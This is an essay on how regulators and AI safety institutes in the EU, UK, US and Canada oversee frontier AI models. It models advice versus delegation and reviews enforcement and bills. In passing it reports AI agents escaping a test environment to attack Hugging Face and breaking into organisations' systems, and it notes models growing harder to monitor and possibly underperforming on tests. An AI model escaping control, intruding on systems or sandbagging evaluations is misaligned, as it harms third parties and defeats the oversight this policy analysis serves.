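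An alert is a yes-or-no recommendation that needs a majority, so it reflects the view of the panel's middle member. That should make it fairly convincing, since a few unusually worried experts can't issue one. But the panel's rules give members little help or reason to investigate. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but the rules don't provide for paying members who prepare an alert on their own initiative. If they need a company's documents, a third of the panel must back the request, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. Even if the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and the two contributors may see the documents, so most members voting on an alert that relied on them would have to trust their colleagues' account.

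The next step is a request for information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand any document it needs to check whether a company is complying, and the company must answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

If the answers aren't enough, or if the panel has raised an alert about a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Article 92 explicitly gives this decision to the Office, but the Commission decides whether to demand access to the model and whether to appoint outside experts to test it.

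The Commission set out how this works in July 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission can require as much access as the company gives its own employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers did. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

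The Commission can then ask for corrective measures under Article 93. It may tell a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A company that releases a plainly dangerous model has probably also broken its duty to reduce the risk.

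The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under Article 101, the EU's Court of Justice can review the size of any fine without having to defer to the Commission.

Companies don't need approval before they release a model in the EU, so a model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. The AI Office therefore has to persuade the Commission, which has interests beyond AI safety. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

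Suppose the legislators who passed the Act want a precaution level of θ, the AI Office wants θ + 0.1, and the Commission, worried about tariffs, wants θ − 0.2. The Office and the Commission are then 0.3 apart, and cheap talk conveys nothing once the gap reaches 0.25. The Commission would therefore set 0.3 for every model, and the legislators would lose 0.123, compared with 0.01 if the AI Office decided. The real difference would be smaller, because the Office can support much of its advice with documents and test logs that the Commission can check.

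### The EU's first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, on or very close to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that provide these models, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two reports had appeared by 26 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the Commission had used the powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the same day that more than 30 companies had received requests. The law firm article on Mondaq, a legal news site, gives 29 August, which probably comes from a LinkedIn message that Virkkunen posted that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's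 *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In the requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and what data they trained on. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

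Recent attacks by AI models had made the safety questions urgent. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. An EU official quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before the news became public.

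By November the Commission was less satisfied with what it knew. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She adds that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

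Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates this contact to October, citing unnamed people, but Virkkunen's public statement is better evidence. The article also reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests, the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research.

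The Commission's position has still improved a good deal since the spring, when it had to wait for companies to offer access. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that OpenAI volunteered access to its model, while the Commission and Anthropic had not yet discussed access after four or five meetings. The Commission can now demand access, but it has to know what to ask for, and the November questions suggest it often doesn't.

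The AI Office has tried to find informants other than the companies themselves by opening channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Employees with a grievance and dissatisfied customers will usually be biased in the opposite direction from the company, so their reports should help to balance its own. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

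Counts of the AI Office's staff differ because they cover different teams. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that will use the new powers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office has 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A campaigner at SaferAI, a French organisation, told her that about 35 people work on enforcement. The official's figures are the best available, and they give a total of 72 enforcers if testers are included. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. For now the compliance team has about one person for each company that received a request in August.

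### The UK: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute, a unit of the government's science and technology department, has no power over AI companies. It tests a model when the developer agrees, then reports its findings to the developer and other parts of the government. In 2024 the government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but in mid-2026 the institute still lacked direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article mainly about its American counterpart.

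Its findings have led companies to change their products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these reports led to fixes. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities the institute found.

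A finding of this kind is persuasive because the company can check it. If the institute has a prompt that gets past a safeguard, the company can type it in and watch the safeguard fail, so the institute's bias hardly matters. The company can't check the institute's estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so it has much more reason to discount that estimate.

Testing by agreement also affects what the institute learns, because a developer can shorten the testing period, withhold the final version of a model, or stop cooperating. An institute that wants access to future models therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of current ones. A minister relying on its reports can't easily tell how much it has done so, since the public sees only the cases in which the two sides cooperated.

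The institute also has influence inside the government. Transformer reports that its work feeds into regulators' regimes and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. These links help its advice reach decision-makers, but they depend on appointments that a new prime minister could reverse.

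### The US: a tester outside the room

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does similar work. It tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and also evaluates foreign models. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. CAISI nevertheless has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

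CAISI's tests have also found serious flaws. OpenAI said in 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new security holes in ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But CAISI's advice had little influence in 2026, when the government made its first major decisions about whether companies could release particular models.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls on them. Legally the decision was the department's, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

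CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on its capabilities. After the decision, he held technical meetings with Anthropic. But it was Bessent and Wiles who then pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and later approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

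This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and CAISI's test results may have shaped the discussion in ways the participants didn't mention, so outsiders can't know what the officials would have decided without the tests. Still, nobody had to ask for CAISI's view, publish it or explain a decision that departed from it.

The White House also interfered with CAISI directly. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. This last step probably matters most for an adviser, because officials have to defend ignoring a public report but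 not one that only the White House sees.

The White House has since been working on voluntary standards for AI models, and CAISI will reportedly have a "crucial" role in them. Two proposals in Congress would give CAISI a firmer position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether CAISI should move to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. Most Democrats objected to the draft because they thought its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad, and by July their opposition had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

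The Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the result. Any bill that hasn't become law by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority may well want a narrower clause on state laws, though the president can still veto any bill it passes.

Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to close it or change its tasks. Officials would still not have to follow CAISI's advice and, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the law might not protect its head from dismissal.

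### Handing the job to private verifiers

A government can also delegate to private experts. The Great American AI Act would have CAISI license and oversee independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI models. Companies developing the most advanced models would need a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Similarly, SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have the state license private verifiers. Developers that obtained a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by a model.

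These two designs give the verifier different amounts of power. An auditor only advises a company that may ignore its findings. If a certificate protects the company in court, the decision to grant one is worth money, and the licensing authority has delegated that decision to the verifier within the limits of the licence.

In both designs, it matters who chooses the verifier. Suppose five licensed verifiers have biases of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 relative to the regulator, and each sets the level of precaution for the models it handles. A company that wants as little precaution as possible will hire the verifier with a bias of −0.2, and the regulator will lose 0.04. If the regulator assigned verifiers at random, its average loss would be 0.02. Competition for clients could raise the loss above 0.04, because a verifier stricter than its rivals will lose business and may relax its standards.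 The EU's rules for outside evaluators reduce this problem, because the Commission appoints them and the company can only submit written objections.

The next table compares the bodies, using "advises" where somebody else takes the decision that affects the model.

| Body | What it may do | Who can overrule or ignore it | What it learns | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand information and access, order a model's withdrawal, impose fines | The EU's courts | Whatever it knows to ask for, plus incident reports and complaints | Decides within limits |
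| EU AI Office | Start evaluations, close the panel's alerts, prepare the Commission's decisions | The Commission | The same as the Commission | Mostly advises |
| EU Scientific Panel | Issue alerts by majority vote | The AI Office | Public evidence, and company documents if the AI Office agrees | Advises |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement and report the results | Developers and ministers | What developers choose to share | Advises |
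| US CAISI | Test models by agreement and report the results | Developers, the Commerce Department and the White House | What developers choose to share | Advises |
| Private verifiers in the Great American AI Act | Audit models under a licence | Developers | Depends on the terms of the audit | Advises |

### Do advisers control the decision anyway?

The table shows formal authority, but an adviser can have real authority without it. Most ministers are like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who approves whatever an informed agent proposes. They can't test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, and if only one body in the government can, its report may determine what they decide.

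The AI Office has the strongest claim to this kind of influence. Its staff write the questions, read the answers and run the evaluations before any commissioner sees a proposal. They can also negotiate with companies. If a company offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The officials who agreed the terms will often have decided the outcome, and the company has a reason to settle with them because the Commission can fine it.

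The British institute has no such threat behind it, yet companies fix the flaws it reports. This is weaker evidence of authority than it seems, because developers don't want criminals to get past their safeguards either. With almost no conflict of interest on this subject, they would listen to any competent adviser. An institute has real authority only if it changes developers' decisions against their preferences. The clearest evidence would be a developer that was ready to release a model and held it back because of the institute's findings. Developers' own safety documents are a poor place to look for such cases, since the companies decide what goes into them.

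The American decisions of 2026 are a better test, because powerful people disagreed about the result. CAISI had the information, but by Transformer's account it had little influence. Aghion and Tirole's argument doesn't apply well here, because their uninformed principal has nobody else to listen to. The president's advisers could listen to Anthropic's competitors, other business leaders and one another, and many of them already knew what they wanted. An expert's knowledge gives it control over a decision only if the decision-makers care enough about the facts to wait for them.

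## Should regulators let safety institutes decide on AI risk or ask them for probabilities?

The regulator in the running example chooses a level of precaution. Some AI decisions are simpler because the regulator only decides whether a company may release a model. In those cases, it seems natural to ask the institute for the probability of a catastrophe and compare it with a fixed limit.

Suppose the regulator values a model's public benefits at 1 and the harm from a catastrophe at 50. If the model has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the expected harm from releasing it equals the benefits lost by blocking it, so the regulator wants to block any model above 2 per cent. The institute has tested the model and estimated its risk. It values the harm at 100, so it wants to block any model above 1 per cent.

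The institute knows that the regulator will act only on whether the reported number is above 2 per cent. If the institute's credence is 1.5 per cent, it will report 3 per cent. If its credence is 0.5 per cent, it has no reason to lie, because it wants a release too. The regulator can therefore infer from a report above 2 per cent only that the institute's credence is above 1 per cent, so the reported probability is in effect a recommendation to block or release.

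### When the regulator should follow the recommendation

Suppose that of every 100 models, 90 carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, eight carry 1.5 per cent and two carry 10 per cent. The institute recommends blocking the ten riskiest. Their average risk is 3.2 per cent, so a regulator that can't tell them apart does best to block all ten.

| Arrangement | Models blocked | Cost per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
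| The regulator knows every risk | 2 | 12.5 |
| The institute decides, or the regulator follows its advice | 10 | 14.5 |
| The regulator releases everything | 0 | 20.5 |

Advice and delegation lead to the same result here, as they do in other yes-or-no decisions when the recommendation is convincing. The institute blocks eight models that the regulator would have released, but its testing is still worth 6 to the regulator.

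The recommendation is no longer convincing if very dangerous models are rarer. With nine models at 1.5 per cent and one at 5 per cent, the average risk is 1.85 per cent, so the regulator releases all ten. Delegating would be even worse, at 14.5 compared with 13.75 for releasing everything. The institute would like to warn the regulator about the model at 5 per cent, but it would give the same warning about the other nine, so it needs evidence that the regulator can check.

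Formal authority matters when someone pressures the regulator. In the first example, a minister who thinks blocking costs more than 1.6, perhaps because the developer is threatening to move abroad, will reject every recommendation to block, so the two models at 10 per cent will go on sale. If the legislature expects ministers to be this easily swayed, it has a reason to give the institute the decision, even though who decides makes no difference in the basic argument.

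### Why graded decisions favour delegation

Regulators can also allow a release on conditions, such as opening a model to vetted users first or requiring safeguards. They can then impose weaker conditions than the institute asks for, and the institute has a reason to ask for stricter ones.

Suppose each step of safeguards costs 0.035 and halves the remaining risk. The regulator adds steps until the risk is down to 0.1 per cent, because another step would cost more than it is worth. An institute that counts the harm twice as heavily would go on to 0.05 per cent. It wants exactly one step more than the regulator whatever its tests show, so it has the constant bias of the running example.

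If the regulator thinks the risk without safeguards is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, with each doubling equally likely, a model needs between 0 and 6.6 steps. At most, the institute can credibly say whether the risk is above about 0.24 per cent. The table shows how much the regulator loses on average compared with knowing the risk exactly, in units of the cost of one step.

| Arrangement | Average loss |
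|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 1.10 |
| Advice | 0.63 |
| Full delegation | 0.28 |
| Delegation with the best ceiling, 5.8 steps | 0.23 |

These losses are the sum of the cost of the safeguards and the expected harm, not squared errors, so one step too few adds 0.44 to the loss and one step too many adds 0.28. The case for delegation therefore doesn't depend on treating excessive and insufficient precaution alike. The ceiling helps little, and it binds on the most dangerous models, so a regulator could reasonably do without it.

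Full delegation beats deciding alone if the institute weighs the harm between 0.36 and about 4.7 times as heavily as the regulator does, and if the regulator is uncertain enough about the risk. For a small update to a familiar model, the regulator can already estimate the risk to within a factor of two and loses only 0.03 by deciding alone, so it should keep the decision.

### Which way an institute leans

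Fear of blame pushes a safety institute towards caution. Recruitment does too, because people who choose to work on AI safety probably worry more about AI risk than the average official. Dependence on developers for access pushes the institute towards leniency.

A safety institute's parent department can bias it in the same direction. The US institute, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because that mission could conflict with safety.

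The direction of the institute's bias matters more here than in the symmetric model. In the release example, an overcautious institute can never make the regulator lose more than 1 per model, the loss from blocking it. A lenient institute that releases a model with a 20 per cent risk makes the regulator lose 9. A legislature that suspects its institute of leaning towards industry should therefore set a minimum level of safeguards. This protects against large losses, while a maximum level for a cautious institute would prevent only small ones.

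### When experts disagree about the risk itself

So far, the regulator and the institute have differed only in how much weight they put on a catastrophe. AI experts disagree much more about how likely one is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The answers are so spread out that the mean is about three times the median.

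Individual estimates range more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, 46 per cent for Paul Christiano, who now works at CAISI, and 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, while other experts put the risk near zero. It warns that many of these experts give no time limit and mean different things by catastrophe. An institute would have to judge a single model, but the surveys cover AI as a whole, so they can't show how much experts would disagree about a particular release.

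A disagreement of this kind doesn't disappear when both sides see the same tests. Under Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies both sides' odds by the same factor. Suppose one candidate to head the institute initially thinks a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. If they see a test result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, the first candidate's estimate rises to 1 per cent and the second's to 53 per cent.

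With a limit of 2 per cent, the first candidate will block the model only if the test results are at least 20 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The second will release it only if the results are more than five times as likely from a safe model. Unless the tests are that decisive, the minister's choice of head determines the decision. Delegation doesn't look attractive to a regulator whose initial credence lies between the candidates', at 1 per cent. For small risks, a head whose credence is always ten times the regulator's acts like one who gives the harm ten times as much weight, which is well above the limit of 4.7.

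Recruitment can produce this gap without anyone intending it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began, ten times the researchers' median. The two surveys worded the question differently and were more than two years apart, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend. Experts also disagree about which dangers to look for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts for their three greatest concerns over the next five years, and only 27 per cent named the most common answer, weapons and cyber attacks.

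Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks nobody should offer such numbers. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he calls them a "gut vibe check" that misleads the public by looking like measurements. He is right that they are imprecise, but a regulator has to judge the risk even if it never states a number. If it releases the model in the example, it is acting as though the risk were below 2 per cent.

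Language models can produce a narrower range of estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent across 241 models, with nine in ten estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, since developers train the models on much of the same text.

The regulator would do better to ask the institute how much likelier the test results would be from a dangerous model than from a safe one, rather than how likely the model is to be dangerous. It can then apply its own starting odds. If the answer is ten times and the regulator started with a 0.5 per cent probability of danger, it arrives at 4.8 per cent and blocks the model. The institute can exaggerate this answer too, but other specialists can check a claim about a test more easily than a forecast.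 The regulator has to choose its starting odds and defend them in public, where disagreements about beliefs belong if elected governments are to settle them.

Regulators can also ask about more concrete events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 70 per cent. The medians don't show the disagreement within each group, but the question is clear enough for everyone to agree later on who was right.

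### Rare feedback, missing information and democracy

Even a clear question may take decades to settle. Suppose one institute puts the risk of catastrophe from each release at 3 per cent and a rival puts it at 0.3 per cent. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the rival by only 1.3 to 1, and after 100 by about 16 to 1. Blocked models provide no evidence. The public can see within a year or two whether a central bank is missing its target, but it could not judge an AI institute that quickly.

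The usual reply is to score the institute on forecasts that resolve sooner, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month. The regulator would learn whether the staff understand their test results and whether they habitually exaggerate. An institute that forecasts broken safeguards well might still be badly wrong about a loss of control over AI, so its record is a reason to trust its cyber security findings more than its overall estimate of AI risk.

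Institutes also depend on what developers tell them, so the rules for incomplete testing affect how much developers reveal. If a model may go on sale whenever the institute runs out of time, a developer gains by answering slowly. If incomplete testing counts against release, the developer has a reason to reveal everything, for the same reason that withholding evidence fails when the regulator knows the evidence exists. A legislature could set a testing deadline that starts running only once the institute has the access it needs, which would keep a slow institute from delaying a cooperative company forever.

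A more basic objection is that unelected experts would be deciding for everyone. Even if a legislature wrote the 2 per cent limit into law and asked the institute only for a probability, an institute that counts the harm as 100 would inflate the probability, as in the release example, and its own limit of 1 per cent would apply. The legislature keeps more control by limiting the institute's decisions with minimum safeguards and a maximum delay, because everyone can see whether the institute has complied.

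Keeping the institute in an advisory role doesn't necessarily give the decision to elected officials either. If nobody in government can block a model, the developer decides, and its directors are unelected. The US government can sometimes step in, and Transformer reports that it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. But *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the administration has no legal authority to require testing before release, and proposes a voluntary scheme instead. A compulsory scheme would need legislation from Congress.

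### What governments and companies propose

The proposals differ mainly in who could stop a release and in what happens when the testers fall behind.

| Proposal | Supporters | What the testers could do | If testing is late or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal blueprint, June 2026 | OpenAI | Test before release and recommend safeguards | The developer may release the model if testing is late |
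| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Anthropic | Publish an assessment on which a government agency could act | Inadequate testing is itself grounds for action |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Gottheimer and Lawler | Review for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and require safeguards | The developer may release the model if the government is late |
| Evaluation clearinghouse, September 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | Audit the developer that the clearinghouse assigns | Not specified |
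| Technology Stability Board, September 2026 | Canada | Test models before release | Not specified |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI could not approve or block a release. Developers would publish its findings and explain how they had responded. The company argues that elected governments should decide how society manages these risks, yet its scheme leaves each release to the developer. In a commentary with the same title, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with the companies. CAISI would be advising developers who have a strong interest in releasing, and in theory its advice would work best on flaws that they also want to fix.

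Anthropic (2026) describes several ways for an agency to block or deter dangerous models. Under one option, "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. For example, it could act if an independent evaluator lacked time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency might also have to persuade a court first. This option would give the evaluator much of the real authority, because the agency couldn't act on a risk that neither the evaluator nor the developer had reported.

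Each company would be subject to the rules it proposes. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios wrote that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and it expected critics to accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Critics could equally say that OpenAI prefers an evaluator with no power over it.

### Power to delay but not to approve

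Regulators could let an institute postpone a release but not approve or ban it. If blocking a model for a year causes a loss of 1 and the loss builds up evenly, a 60-day delay causes a loss of about 0.16, which limits the damage an overcautious institute can do. Its staff would also never have to declare a model safe, so they would have less reason to fear blame. But a delay is useful only if somebody can use the time to fix the model or if another body can make the delay permanent.

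The American AI Security Act comes close to the delegation that the theory favours. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to a model before release and would generally have to adopt the safeguards it recommended. The NSA would therefore make a graded decision within a time limit. However, the reviews would cover cyber attacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and MeriTalk mentions no review of whether developers could lose control of a model.

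Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports on another bill, which would apply after release and let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Outsiders can verify an incident, so the order would depend less on anyone's probability estimate. But the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted as an incident.

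### Fixed thresholds and checkable tests

Bills can fix some limits in advance. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, with a threshold of one incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. But somebody still has to judge whether a model creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident.

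A threshold binds more firmly if it refers to a test result that others can reproduce. A rule might require extra safeguards for any model that completes a certain share of a fixed set of hacking tasks. The developer can run the same tasks, so the institute's bias matters little. But developers might train their models to do badly on the tasks, and the tasks would soon be out of date, so the institute would need some freedom to replace them.

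Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI systems can speed up their own development. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop measures of this speed-up with help from the companies whose systems it would measure. For now, regulators can use checkable results mainly for cyber and biological risks. They still have to rely on somebody's judgement about loss of control, where differences between experts' probabilities also matter most.

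### Who chooses the evaluators

A government that relies on private evaluators has to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body to accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including those that ended Chevron deference and let presidents dismiss agency heads, have made agencies less independent, and that federally supervised private auditors could partly fill the gap.

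Randomly assigning auditors to developers removes the race to please clients, but auditors can still hold different beliefs about risk. Two accredited auditors with initial risk estimates of 0.1 and 10 per cent could give opposite verdicts on the same model, so a developer's result would depend on luck. Several auditors could examine each model, and the middle verdict would count. Khan suggests a simpler route. With only about five leading developers in the United States, a government team might do the work faster and more independently.

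### Canada's Technology Stability Board

National institutes' decisions also affect people in other countries. In September 2026, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Evan Solomon, his minister for AI, described a larger role for it, telling reporters that it would test models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

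*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries also asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

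A body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would only advise governments, but advising many at once can make its reports more honest. Suppose the body wants every country to set precaution at θ, while one government wants 0.1 less and another wants 0.1 more. If it exaggerates the risk publicly to correct the first, it makes the second overshoot by more. A body that cares equally about both does best to report θ exactly. This works only if the governments' leanings balance, and governments competing for AI investment may all lean towards less precaution.

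The proposal has some support in Europe. Uuk reports that the campaign groups that wrote to EU leaders in November also asked them to back the board. On 3 December, Solomon said that the board had become more urgent and that Canada was working with its allies, but he didn't say whether governments had agreed to create it (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).
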